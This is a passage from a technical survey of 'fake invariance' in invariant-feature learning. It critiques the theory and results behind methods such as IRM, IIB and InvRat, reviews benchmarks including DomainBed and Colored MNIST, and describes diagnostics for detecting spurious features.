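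The proof assumes that the learned feature is a weighted sum $az_c+bz_s$ of one invariant and one spurious feature, which are independent given the label. All three have a variance of 1 given the label, so $a^2+b^2=1$. A standard inequality for sums of independent variables then gives

$$H(az_c+bz_s\mid Y)\ \ge\ H(z_c\mid Y)+b^2\big(H(z_s\mid Y)-H(z_c\mid Y)\big).$$

Finally, Nguyen and colleagues assume that $H(z_c\mid Y)<H(z_s\mid Y)$, meaning that the invariant feature varies less within each label than the spurious one. The right-hand side is then smallest at $b=0$, so limiting the conditional entropy to exactly $H(z_c\mid Y)$ forces the learner to drop the spurious feature.

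The last assumption cannot hold in the Gaussian model. A Gaussian variable with variance 1 has an entropy of $\tfrac12\log(2\pi\mathrm{e})\approx1.419$ nats, so the two conditional entropies are equal. Every mixture with $a^2+b^2=1$ also has this entropy, so the penalty does not distinguish between them. For the digit and the stamp, the opposite of the assumption holds. The digit's conditional entropy is 0.811 bits and the stamp's is 0.469 bits, so the penalty favors the stamp.

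The proof also does not cover a representation that keeps $z_c$ and $p\cdot z_s$ as separate outputs. For continuous features, the entropy of the pair given the label is the sum of the two entropies, and the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative. If the network scales $p\cdot z_s$ down until its variance given the label is below about 0.059, adding it lowers the total entropy. Even where the proof applies, the right limit depends on $H(z_c\mid Y)$, which the learner does not know in advance.

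Nguyen and colleagues report 85.7% accuracy for their method on the ten-colour digits, about 14 points above IB-IRM. On Colored MNIST, their method reached only 17.5%, and none of the five methods exceeded 18.4%. They report 16.5% for IRM on that dataset, while Ahuja and colleagues report 67.0%. Model selection probably explains the difference between the two IRM results, since Nguyen and colleagues chose models by their accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, where relying on colour improves accuracy.

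## Does giving fake features their own place in the causal graph help?

Giving fake features their own place in the causal graph helps if they only repeat what the invariant features reveal about the label, but not if they add information, as they do in the Gaussian model. In a 2024 AAAI paper on fake invariance, Chen and colleagues argue that earlier remedies fail because their causal models have no variable for fake features. They add one and derive a fix from the new model.

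### Causal graphs

A structural causal model has one equation per variable, giving its value in terms of its direct causes and random noise. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, and a new environment amounts to an intervention. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) requires in its definition that the arrows form no cycle, even after an intervention.

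The graph also shows which variables are independent. If $A$ causes $B$ and $B$ causes $C$, then $A$ and $C$ are usually dependent, but they become independent once we know $B$. The same is true if $B$ is a common cause of $A$ and $C$. If $B$ is a common effect, $A$ and $C$ may be independent, but they usually become dependent once we know $B$. For example, rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated, but if we know that the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely.

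### The argument for a new graph

Let $z_f=g(z_s)$ be a fake feature, computed from the spurious features by some function $g$. In symbols, the two conditions that Chen and colleagues attach to it are

$$Y\perp e\mid z_c,z_f\qquad\text{and}\qquad Y\not\perp e\mid z_f.$$

So a fake feature is invariant together with $z_c$ but not by itself.

Chen and colleagues compare these conditions with two standard graphs, which correspond to the partially and fully informative cases of Ahuja and colleagues. The table lists each variable's direct causes, leaving out noise. The last column shows the new graph.

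| Variable | Partially informative | Fully informative | Combined graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_c$ | $e$ | $e,\ z_s$ | $e,\ z_f$ |
| $Y$ | $z_c$ | $z_c$ | $z_c$ |
| $z_s$ | $e,\ Y$ | $e,\ z_c$ | $e,\ Y$ |
| $z_f$ | – | – | $e,\ z_c$ |
| $X$ | $z_c,\ z_s$ | $z_c,\ z_s$ | $z_c,\ z_s$ |

In the partially informative graph, $z_s$ is a common effect of the environment and the label. Knowing $z_s$ therefore makes the two dependent, even when $z_c$ is also known, so the pair $(z_c,z_s)$ fails the first condition. Chen and colleagues conclude that this graph cannot include fake features. The second condition also rules out fake features as part of $z_c$.

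In the fully informative graph, the environment and the spurious features can affect the label only through $z_c$. The pair $(z_c,z_s)$ therefore satisfies the first condition, while $z_s$ alone depends on the environment, so $z_s$ fits the definition of a fake feature. But most spurious features in practice, such as image backgrounds, fit the partially informative graph better. The combined graph therefore includes both kinds, with $z_f$ playing the role $z_s$ has in the fully informative graph. Chen and colleagues would switch off the part with $z_f$ when there are enough training environments to expose every spurious feature.

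### Problems with the graph

As written, the combined graph contains a cycle, because $z_c$ and $z_f$ depend on each other. The fully informative graph also has a cycle in this version, although Ahuja and colleagues originally drew it without one. Removing $z_f$ from the causes of $z_c$ would fix the combined graph without affecting the repair. The input $X$ should also depend on $z_f$, since a learner cannot use a feature that does not affect its input.

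A more serious problem is that fake features do occur in the partially informative case. Ahuja and colleagues place the Gaussian model there, and Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that it contains fake features. It is a mistake to assume that whatever holds for $z_s$ as a whole holds for every function of it. A graph guarantees the independences implied by its missing arrows, but not that every dependence it allows is present. The changes in several spurious features can cancel in a particular weighted sum, which is how the direction $p$ arises.

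The fake feature $p\cdot z_s$ also doesn't satisfy both defining conditions over any single range of environments. On the training environments, it is invariant by itself, so it meets only the first condition. Over all possible environments, its relation to the label can reverse, so it meets only the second. In a graph, $e$ is a single variable, so it cannot stand for the training environments in one condition and all environments in the other.

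Chen and colleagues do offer a proof of the second condition. They want to show that

$$I(Y;e\mid z_f)\ \ge\ I(Y;e\mid z_s)\ >\ 0,$$

but the lemma in their appendix gives the first inequality in the opposite direction. It therefore puts an upper limit on $I(Y;e\mid z_f)$ and leaves open whether it is zero. The lemma also assumes that the fake feature has the same distribution given the label in every environment. If the label frequencies are the same everywhere too, as in the Gaussian model, this assumption makes the fake feature invariant by itself and so contradicts the second condition.

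In the combined graph, the label depends only on $z_c$, so the fake features $z_f$ add nothing to the prediction once $z_c$ is known. Yet Chen and colleagues also say that fake features lower the training loss when combined with $z_c$. That is true in the Gaussian model, but it cannot be true of the best classifier in their graph.

### The case against the information bottleneck

Proposition 1 concerns the two penalties in the invariant information bottleneck (IIB) of Li and colleagues. According to the proposition, there is a representation $Z$ with as many dimensions as $z_c$ that includes some fake features and satisfies

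$$\lambda I(Y;e\mid Z)+\beta I(X;Z)\ \le\ \lambda I(Y;e\mid z_c,z_f)+\beta I(X;z_c,z_f)$$

for all positive $\lambda$ and $\beta$. The proof replaces some of the invariant features with fake ones. It takes the first term to be zero on both sides, and a subset of the features cannot contain more information about the input than the full set.

This inequality is too weak to show that the bottleneck fails. It compares $Z$ with a representation that keeps everything, but the relevant comparison is with $z_c$ alone, which satisfies the same inequality. It also leaves out the part of the IIB objective that rewards predicting the label.

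The proof also has a gap when there is only one invariant feature. Replacing that feature leaves a representation with only fake features, so $I(Y;e\mid Z)$ is positive by the second condition, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the inequality false. The earlier example with the digit and the stamp shows that IIB can keep fake features, but the proposition doesn't prove it.

### How the repair works

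The repair, called interplay invariant learning, starts from a representation that InvRat or IIB has learned. Chen and colleagues assume that this first stage has removed the ordinary spurious features, so that $\Phi(X)$ consists of $z_c$ and $z_f$. The method must then separate the two.

In the combined graph, the invariant features still help to predict the label when the fake ones are known, but not the other way round. If $A$ is the part of the representation to keep and $B$ is the rest, the aim is therefore to minimize

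$$I(Y;B\mid A)-\lambda\, I(Y;A\mid B).$$

Each term is a difference between two entropies, so the objective equals

$$H(Y\mid A)-\lambda H(Y\mid B)+(\lambda-1)H(Y\mid A,B).$$

The last term is the same for every split, so a good split only needs $A$ to predict the label well and $B$ to predict it badly.

A small selector network makes the split by giving each feature in the representation a weight between 0 and 1. Multiplying the features by these weights gives $A$, and multiplying them by one minus the weights gives $B$. Training lowers the prediction loss on $A$ and raises it on $B$, with $\lambda=0.1$ in all the experiments. The method alternates between a pass of selector training and ten steps of fine-tuning the InvRat or IIB networks until accuracy on the training environments stops improving.

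This split relies on an independence that holds only if the first stage worked. Chen and colleagues claim that $z_f$ is independent of the label given both $z_c$ and $z_s$, but this is false in their graph. The environment affects both $z_f$ and $z_s$, and the label also affects $z_s$, so conditioning on $z_s$ makes $z_f$ and the label dependent. The claim is true given $z_c$ alone. Any ordinary spurious features left in the representation could therefore mislead the selector.

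Proposition 2 states that if $I(Y;B\mid A)=0$ and $I(Y;A\mid B)>0$, then $A$ is either $z_c$ or the whole representation. Choosing the whole representation is useless because it removes nothing, but Chen and colleagues show in their appendix that it scores better. This is because an empty $B$ predicts the label as badly as possible, while a $B$ that contains the fake features may predict it quite well. They therefore add a term that rewards mutual information between $A$ and $B$, which is zero when $B$ is empty and is estimated by a separate neural network.

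### When the selector chooses correctly

Two small examples show what this objective favors. In the first, the digit determines the label, and a redundant shortcut agrees with the label 85% of the time in the pooled data. In the second, the digit is wrong 25% of the time and the stamp in the corner is wrong 10% of the time, with errors that are independent given the label. The table gives $H(Y\mid A)-0.1\,H(Y\mid B)$ in bits, before the extra term is added, and lower values are better.

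| Features kept in $A$ | Digit and redundant shortcut | Digit and stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | −0.061 | 0.764 |
| Shortcut or stamp | 0.610 | 0.388 |
| Both | −0.100 | 0.299 |
| Neither | 1.000 | 0.960 |

Without the extra term, keeping both features is best in both examples. For either way of separating the two features, the extra term is worth 0.390 bits times its weight in the first example and 0.119 bits times its weight in the second. In the first example, any weight above 0.1 makes keeping only the digit the best choice, so the repair works as intended.

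In the second example, the selector keeps both features if the weight is below about 0.75 and only the stamp above that. It never keeps only the digit. The extra term can force a split, but because mutual information is symmetric, it doesn't determine which half is kept. The rest of the objective does, and it always favors the half that predicts the label better in training.

The same happens in the worked Gaussian example, where $p\cdot z_s$ predicts the label better than the invariant feature in both environments. If the selector had to separate the two, it would discard the invariant one. Proposition 2 does not help here, because $p\cdot z_s$ always adds information to $z_c$, so only keeping everything satisfies the proposition's conditions.

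### Results on the diagnostic data

Chen and colleagues built two data sets to match their graph. Both start from the ten-colour digits, where the digit is the invariant feature and its matching colour is the fake feature. The digit appears with a picture from CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, or with a coloured object from COCO, and the category of this picture is the ordinary spurious feature. Each data set has two training environments of 20,000 images. In one environment, the digit always has its own colour, and in the other it has a 10% chance of getting a random colour instead. The link between the digit's class and the picture varies in the same way, except that 25% of the class labels are first changed at random.

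The colour in these data is a redundant shortcut, like the one in the first small example. Colour alone would fail the environment test, because it identifies the digit 100% of the time in one environment and 91% in the other. These data therefore test the repair in the case where it should work, but not in the case of the cancellation in the Gaussian model.

The table gives test accuracy when the colour, the picture or both are random. IB-IRM is the entropy-based method of Ahuja and colleagues.

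| Method | CIFAR: picture | CIFAR: colour | CIFAR: both | COCO: picture | COCO: colour | COCO: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 11.87% | 13.76% | 10.13% | 10.24% | 11.47% | 9.67% |
| IRM | 59.58% | 53.43% | 50.06% | 49.67% | 54.26% | 47.19% |
| IB-IRM | 66.98% | 70.42% | 59.71% | 56.91% | 63.92% | 55.27% |
| InvRat | 63.39% | 65.75% | 60.89% | 53.07% | 61.75% | 51.33% |
| InvRat with repair | 64.47% | 69.23% | 64.40% | 58.86% | 66.42% | 56.16% |
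| IIB | 70.98% | 69.42% | 66.23% | 61.14% | 66.38% | 57.62% |
| IIB with repair | 70.19% | 70.54% | 68.37% | 63.72% | 69.59% | 62.35% |

The repair raises accuracy in every comparison except one. On the CIFAR version, it helps more when the colour is random than when the picture is random, which supports the claim that it targets the fake feature. But on the COCO version, InvRat gains 5.8 points when the picture is random and 4.7 when the colour is. The best result with random colours on the CIFAR version is 70.54%, barely above the 70.42% that IB-IRM reaches without any repair.

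Chen and colleagues give no error margins for these figures. Li and colleagues reported a margin of 4.8 points for IIB on the ten-colour digits without added pictures, so a gain of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

ERM's accuracy is close to 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits, even when only one of the two shortcuts is random. This is hard to explain, because a network that relied on just one shortcut, either the colour or the picture, should do well when only the other changes. The network may have learned particular pairs of colours and pictures, or the test data may have weakened both shortcuts at once.

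Some of the accuracies on held-out data from the training environments are also suspect. Four of the seven methods have the same figure for the CIFAR and COCO versions: 94.49% for IRM, 96.14% for IB-IRM, 89.25% for InvRat and 91.72% for InvRat with the repair. Four matches to the second decimal place are very unlikely with different images, so this is probably a copying error. It doesn't directly affect the figures in the table above, but it is a reason to treat them with caution.

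Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method on the COCO version and measured accuracy with random colours. When they trained InvRat with the repair but switched off the selector for testing, accuracy fell from 66.42% to 62.46%, close to the 61.75% of plain InvRat, so most of the gain depends on the selector. Training without the mutual-information term gave 64.26% for InvRat and 67.89% for IIB, which preserves about half of each gain. According to the theory, a selector trained without this term should keep everything and therefore not improve accuracy. Some of the improvement must therefore come from something else, such as the extra layers or the additional training.

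### Results on standard image data

The last experiment uses five data sets from DomainBed, a testbed for comparing methods under equal conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced it. Office-Home and DomainNet contain images of everyday objects in several styles, such as photographs and clip art. Chen and colleagues chose the training settings by holding out each training environment in turn and averaging the accuracy on the held-out environments.

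| Data set | ERM | InvRat | InvRat with repair | IIB | IIB with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.2% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 77.6% |
| PACS | 83.0% | 83.5% | 84.6% | 83.9% | 85.8% |
| Office-Home | 65.7% | 66.2% | 66.3% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Terra Incognita | 41.4% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 45.8% | 47.6% |
| DomainNet | 40.6% | 35.1% | 40.1% | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| Average | 61.6% | 61.3% | 62.9% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

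About two thirds of InvRat's average gain comes from DomainNet, where plain InvRat scored well below ERM and the repair only brought it up to about ERM's level. IIB's gains are more evenly spread. But the figures for ERM and plain IIB are identical to those Li and colleagues published, so Chen and colleagues probably copied them rather than rerunning the methods. If so, part of the difference could come from changes in the setup. Li and colleagues also reported a margin of 2.3 points for IIB on DomainNet, more than twice the gain there.

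The baselines vary between papers by about as much as the repair adds. Under the same selection rule, ERM averages 62.9% on these five data sets in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results, the same as InvRat with the repair. In *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching* (2022), the average for the distribution-matching method CORAL is 63.4%, one point below IIB with the repair.

Even a reliable gain on these data sets would not show that the repair had removed fake features, since nobody knows which features in them are fake. Chen and colleagues say only that removing fake features is probably why the results improved. There seems to be no published replication or criticism of the method. Yoshida and Slavakis also address spurious features that pass as invariant, but they changed the IRMv1 penalty instead of the causal graph.

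## What have experiments across methods found, and how can fake invariance be detected?

Invariant-feature learners have clearly outperformed ordinary training mainly in experiments where researchers planted a shortcut and varied its strength between training environments. On benchmarks assembled from existing data, the gains have been small or absent. A poor score is not enough to show fake invariance, because failed optimization or bad tuning can also cause one. A learner with fake invariance passes its environment test, so detecting the problem usually requires a new environment or a deliberate change to the suspected features.

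Rosenfeld and colleagues trained only IRM and ERM, and covered V-REx and other objectives by proof. They are sometimes credited with showing experimentally that the whole family of methods fails, but the experimental evidence across methods comes from other researchers.

### Six linear unit tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) introduced six small problems with known solutions. Three of the team had helped create IRM.

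In the first problem, a regression, the invariant features cause the target and the target causes the spurious features. The second problem imitates the cows and camels example. Its invariant features determine the label but are a hundred times smaller than the background features, and the background matches the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time in the three environments. The third problem is the Gaussian model with weak invariant features, equal variances and a random spurious mean for each environment. The remaining problems are rotated copies of these three, in which every input mixes invariant and spurious features.

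By default, each problem has five invariant features, five spurious features and three environments of 10,000 examples. To test a model, Aubin and colleagues shuffle the spurious features across the examples in an environment. This keeps the overall distribution of the spurious features but removes their link to the label. Shuffling doesn't affect a model that ignores these features.

They compared ERM and IRMv1 with two other methods. Inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA) penalizes differences between the gradients of the environments' losses. AND-mask updates a weight only if its gradient has the same sign in most environments. The oracle is ERM trained on data with the spurious features shuffled. The table gives the error after the spurious features are shuffled, averaged over the three environments.

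| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | IGA | AND-mask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (squared error) | 13.4 | 11.2 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Regression, rotated | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.7 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Cows and camels | 42% | 45% | 45% | 44% | 0% |
| Cows and camels, rotated | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Gaussian | 48% | 49% | 47% | 34% | 0% |
| Gaussian, rotated | 48% | 49% | 48% | 47% | 0% |

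Only IRMv1 and AND-mask came close to the oracle, and only on the regression problems. The failures on the two classification problems look equally bad but have different causes.

On the cows and camels problem, IRMv1's errors in the three environments were 43%, 50% and 42%, the same as those of a classifier that uses only the background. But the background does not pass the environment test, since an animal on grass is a cow 89% of the time in the first environment and more than 99% of the time in the third. The invariant features allow a perfect classifier with no penalty, so IRMv1 missed a solution that scores better on its own objective. Aubin and colleagues explain that the invariant features are tiny and need very large weights, which gradient descent is slow to reach.

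The Gaussian problem does have a fake solution, because three environments are fewer than five spurious features. With the noise that the paper states, the fake direction would typically misclassify about 0.1% of the training examples, and the invariant features about 24%. (The oracle's error of 0% suggests that the actual experiments used less noise.)

Aubin and colleagues then varied the number of environments from two to ten. On the Gaussian problem, IRMv1 and AND-mask approached the oracle at about six environments, one more than the number of spurious features. The theory predicts this threshold when the variances are equal. Adding spurious features while keeping three environments made every method worse. Together, these changes in performance are much better evidence of fake invariance than any single score. IRMv1 also worked under the rotation, but AND-mask did not, presumably because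 AND-mask compares gradients one weight at a time.

The researchers chose each method's settings on unshuffled validation data, where the spurious features still predicted the label, so some of the failures may come from the tuning.

### Two early comparisons on real data

The first version of DomainBed, from 2020, compared nine methods on seven image data sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks and chose the settings in three ways: using held-back data from the training environments, holding out each training environment in turn, and using data from the test environment. The table gives average accuracy over all seven data sets and for Colored MNIST alone.

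| Settings chosen on | ERM | IRM | Best method | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Held-out training environment | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method improved on ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strength to a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning. But they point out that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven data sets where the environment changes how the image relates to the label. In the other six, the environment mostly changes what the images look like, so results on them provide little evidence about fake invariance.

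Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They moved from an artificial version of the task to real text in three steps. The artificial version used single letters in place of sentences, with a planted letter as the shortcut. When the shortcut reversed, ERM scored 0% and IRM scored 100%.

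Next they added a marker to each example in a real data set and fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model. The marker agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.

| Marker agrees with the label | ERM | IRM | Trained without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 93.5% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| 33% of the time | 85.2% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| Never | 79.2% | 83.5% | 88.9% |

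IRM removed less than half of the damage. ERM also did far better than it did in the artificial task, because the sentences themselves predicted the label better than the marker did.

The last step used shortcuts already present in the data, such as negation words that often appear with a contradiction. On examples where such a shortcut misleads, IRM raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.1% in one data set and the F1 score from 62.7 to 64.1 in another, with large variation between runs. In the first data set, annotators disagreed more about these examples, so some errors probably come from the difficulty of the examples rather than from the shortcut.

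IRM tended to lose its advantage when the shortcut was weaker or appeared in fewer examples, or when there was less training data. On the smaller data sets, some IRM runs had near-chance accuracy even on the training environments. IRM was also no better than ERM on two outside test sets with somewhat different shortcuts.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Gains have remained small in more recent work. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested text classifiers on data that combine two sources, such as clinical notes from two sites. In training, about 20% of the texts from one source and 80% from the other have positive labels, so a model can use signs of the source as a shortcut. The test data reverse these rates.

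Averaged over three data sets, accuracy in the worst group was 57% for ERM and 59% for IRM. Discarding examples until the source no longer predicted the label gave 65%, the best result of the 18 methods. Repeating examples for the same purpose gave 64%.

This is not a clean test for fake invariance, because the desired features themselves fail IRM's test. Suppose a word appears in 75% of positive texts and 25% of negative ones in both sources. A text containing it is positive with probability 43% in the first source and 92% in the second, because the label frequencies differ. If the sources serve as IRM's environments, as the toolkit's description implies, IRM's constraint discourages the model from using this word. Discarding examples to balance the labels removes the conflict.

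Other recent work questions the benchmarks. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that a later image benchmark, NICO++, showed that earlier data sets covered only a narrow range of shifts. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the environments in standard image benchmarks are not well separated. It also reports that CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, does well on these benchmarks without further training, possibly because its training data included similar or identical images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) had already listed pretrained weights as a gap in DomainBed's rules.

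A benchmark is misspecified for detecting fake invariance if spurious features still help in its test environment. A method that removes those features then loses accuracy, while one that keeps them looks robust. One warning sign is that models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in the test environment. Tan and colleagues note that researchers have often observed this relation on other benchmarks, but it did not hold in their own experiments, where the shortcut reverses.

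### Which text shortcuts survive IRM?

The most detailed recent study of IRM on text is *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, by Paul Grunenwald and colleagues. They kept the pretrained language model DistilBERT fixed and trained only a linear classifier on the 768 numbers it produces for each text, so ERM and IRMv1 had the same features and trainable weights.

The study covers three ways a shortcut can arise. In the first, the label produces the shortcut. The researchers inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout each text, and the word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the second, a hidden variable affects both the label and the inserted word. The word mismatched that variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other. In the third, selection bias, the researchers kept mostly texts in which an existing property,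 such as length, matched the label. The test environment reversed each shortcut completely.

The table gives test accuracy for ERM and then IRM on three tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, classifying news articles by topic, and classifying films by genre.

| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced by the label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
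| Hidden common cause | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine comparisons, by 7 to 58 points, but its accuracy in the training environments was 2 to 12 points lower. Its advantage tended to be larger when the shortcut's strength differed more between environments, though even a small difference often helped.

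These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the penalty weight based on accuracy under the reversed shortcut. The middle row also involves an unexplained conflict, since the paper describes IRM as consistently better, but ERM beat every version of IRM on all the hidden-cause tasks in the search for the penalty weight. The figures also do not show how much the models still relied on the shortcuts, because there was no model trained without the shortcuts for comparison.

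Two further experiments used less artificial shortcuts. In one, the classifier had to tell two professions apart from short biographies. The person's gender matched the profession's usual gender 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. IRM did worst on attorneys and paralegals, with 47.1% accuracy. DistilBERT represents these two professions' biographies very similarly, so the low score could come from remaining reliance on gender, weak information about the profession, or both.

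In the other experiment, a shortcut clearly survived. The researchers changed an actor's name in 5% of film reviews, to Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and to Adam Sandler in negative ones. This rule always held in one environment and held 85% of the time in the other. They then tested each review with its original text, the matching name and the misleading name.

| Name in the test review | ERM | IRM, penalty weight 100 |
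|---|---|---|
| Original text | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Matching name | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Misleading name | 57.4% | 67.1% |

With IRM, both names now push the prediction towards "positive". Putting Morgan Freeman into negative reviews lowers accuracy by 14.8 points, while putting Adam Sandler into positive reviews raises it by 5.1 points. Because these effects partly cancel, the misleading name lowers accuracy by only about five points on average, which can make IRM seem to have lost most of its sensitivity to the names. A weaker penalty of 10 raised accuracy from ERM's 73.9% to 74.5%, but left much more of the shortcut in place.

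The name probably survived because a cue in 5% of the reviews contributes too little to the penalty. It is not an example of fake invariance, because its reliability differed between the environments and the full test could have excluded it. The study shows that IRM can suppress a single shortcut that varies between environments, but it does not test the harder case in which several such shortcuts cancel out.

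### Telling fake invariance from other failures

When researchers add the shortcut to the data themselves, they can train a reference model without it and compare the two solutions under the learner's objective. If the reference model scores better, the optimizer failed, as it did on the cows and camels. If the learner's solution scores better, the objective rewards the shortcut, and the solution is fake invariance if it also passes the full environment test on fresh data from the training environments.

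Other causes of failure have different signs. A collapsed model also does badly on the training environments. If the invariant features are weak, the reference model also scores low. Bad tuning is likely if better settings raise accuracy substantially, as in DomainBed, where IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST rose from 51.8% to 70.2%.

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, divide a model's error in new environments into four parts. They keep the representation fixed and fit new classifiers on top of it:

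1. Underfitting is the model's error in the training environments.
2. Inseparability is the extra error that remains in the new environments even with the best classifier for them.
3. Misalignment is the further error from requiring one classifier to fit the training and new environments together.
4. Classifier error is what the model's actual classifier adds to that.

The earlier Gaussian example shows fake invariance in these terms. It has two training environments, and the new environments reverse their spurious means.

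| Representation | Underfitting | Inseparability | Misalignment | Classifier error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 15.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15.9% |
| $p\cdot z_s$ | 9.6% | 0% | 40.4% | 40.4% | 90.4% |
| Both | 5.0% | 0% | 10.9% | 51.4% | 67.3% |

Fake features produce misalignment and classifier error but not inseparability. An ordinary shortcut learned by ERM can produce the same pattern, so the environment test is still needed to distinguish them.

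Galstyan and colleagues found this pattern on a version of Colored MNIST in which each environment has its own colour for each digit. A representation that maps the training environments' colours to digits passes the environment test exactly but fails on new colours. Nearly all the methods, including IRM, ERM and CORAL, usually had errors above 80% in the new environment. The exception was a method that penalized any dependence between the representation and the environment, which had an error of 9% when the penalty was set to the right strength.

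On images of lymph nodes from different hospitals, the main problem was inseparability, meaning that training had damaged the information needed to recognize tumours in the new hospital's images. Choosing better among the extracted features would not have been enough. Using a fixed pretrained network reduced ERM's test error from 28.7% to 7.7%, while IRM had an error of 8.1% on the same network. Poor test results can therefore require either better features or a better choice among the existing ones.

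### Comparing label means between environments

The most direct check is to apply the environment test to fresh data. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, describe a version that divides the model's outputs into bins. One can then compute the average label in each bin for each environment and add up the squared differences:

$$D=\sum_b\big(\bar y_{b,e}-\bar y_{b,e'}\big)^2,$$

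where $\bar y_{b,e}$ is the average label in bin $b$ in environment $e$. Random variation alone makes $D$ positive. Reassigning the environment names at random within each bin shows how large it would be by chance.

This check can catch failures that IRMv1's penalty misses, such as the one in Kamath and colleagues' counterexample, and fresh data can expose a network that has memorized its training examples. But its result depends on how the bins are chosen, and a bin with examples from only one environment allows no comparison between environments.

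Passing the test means that the model's output relates to the label in the same way in the environments compared, up to sampling error and bin width, but it does not show which features the model uses. Fake features also pass, and collecting more data from the same environments does not change that. The $\hat\gamma$ diagnostic described earlier can miss them too.

### Holding out an environment

An environment not used for training or tuning provides a real test of invariance, but accuracy is the wrong measure because it can favor the fake feature. In the Gaussian example, the fake feature is more accurate than the invariant one when the held-out environment is the one with spurious mean $(1,1)$ and variance 1.

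Comparing the label's mean across environments at the same value of $p\cdot z_s$ would expose the fake invariance. When $p\cdot z_s$ equals 1, the label is positive with probability 90.2% in the training environments and 94.1% in the new environment. Reliably detecting a difference of this size takes roughly 700 examples near that value in each environment.

The spurious feature's relation to the label also has to differ between the held-out environment and the training environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows this by adding a fourth environment to Colored MNIST and holding out each environment in turn. When colour agreed with the label in the added environment, accuracy was still far lower in the reversed environment than in a typical one. When colour was mostly reversed in the added environment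 too, the gap nearly disappeared. Only one of the original three environments is reversed, so holding it out leaves no reversed environment to train on.

Passing a test in a new environment proves that the relation holds in one more environment. In the Gaussian model, a pass is strong evidence against a fake direction if the environment was drawn at random, because a fake direction fixed beforehand would almost certainly fail. The evidence is much weaker if the new environment shares cameras or collection methods with the old ones. If the researchers then add this environment to the training data, it adds only one more equation, and a new fake direction may satisfy all the equations.

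### Shuffling and editing features

Researchers can detect fake invariance without a new environment if they can identify a suspected feature and change it separately. In the first environment of the Gaussian example, the predictor that uses both $z_c$ and $p\cdot z_s$ is 93.2% accurate. Shuffling the spurious features lowers this to 68.5%, while the invariant predictor stays at 84.1%. The test works even though the fake feature is perfectly invariant in training, because shuffling breaks a relation that held in every training environment.

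For images and text, researchers can edit a feature instead of shuffling it, for example by recolouring a digit or replacing an actor's name. Reporting each kind of edit separately is important because opposite effects can cancel in an average, as the film reviews show. Edits can also create unnatural inputs, and a model's output may change because the input is unusual rather than because the feature changed.

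Tan and colleagues recommend a related stress test that resamples the test data so that the correlation between source and label changes gradually from one direction to the other. In their three main data sets, ERM's worst-group accuracy followed this correlation closely, with $R^2$ values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97. Its accuracy on the training distribution did not predict its accuracy after the correlation reversed.

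Another test is to search for the distribution shift that most increases a model's error. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) does this for coloured digits, varying only the relation between colour and label. The worst-case error was about 95% for ERM and 65% for IRM, compared with 25% for a classifier trained on grey images. IRM therefore did better than ERM but still relied on colour.

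Passing such a test shows only that the model tolerates the tested changes to the named feature on the kind of data used. The model may still rely on spurious features that nobody thought to change. In the study by Dranker and colleagues, IRM reduced the errors from the shortcuts that its environments targeted, but did no better than ERM on outside tests with other shortcuts.

### Choosing a model without test data

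Every method needs settings such as the penalty weight, and researchers usually choose them by picking the model with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the training environments. This favors models that use spurious features. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes many of the low scores in DomainBed to this selection method. Even if a method found the invariant features in some runs, selection could discard those runs.

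Holding out each training environment in turn suits the goal better, but it assumes that the test environment is similar to the training environments. On Colored MNIST, this method did worse than ordinary validation for both ERM and IRM. It also trains each trial model on fewer environments, which matters when the number of environments is close to the minimum needed to exclude fake features.

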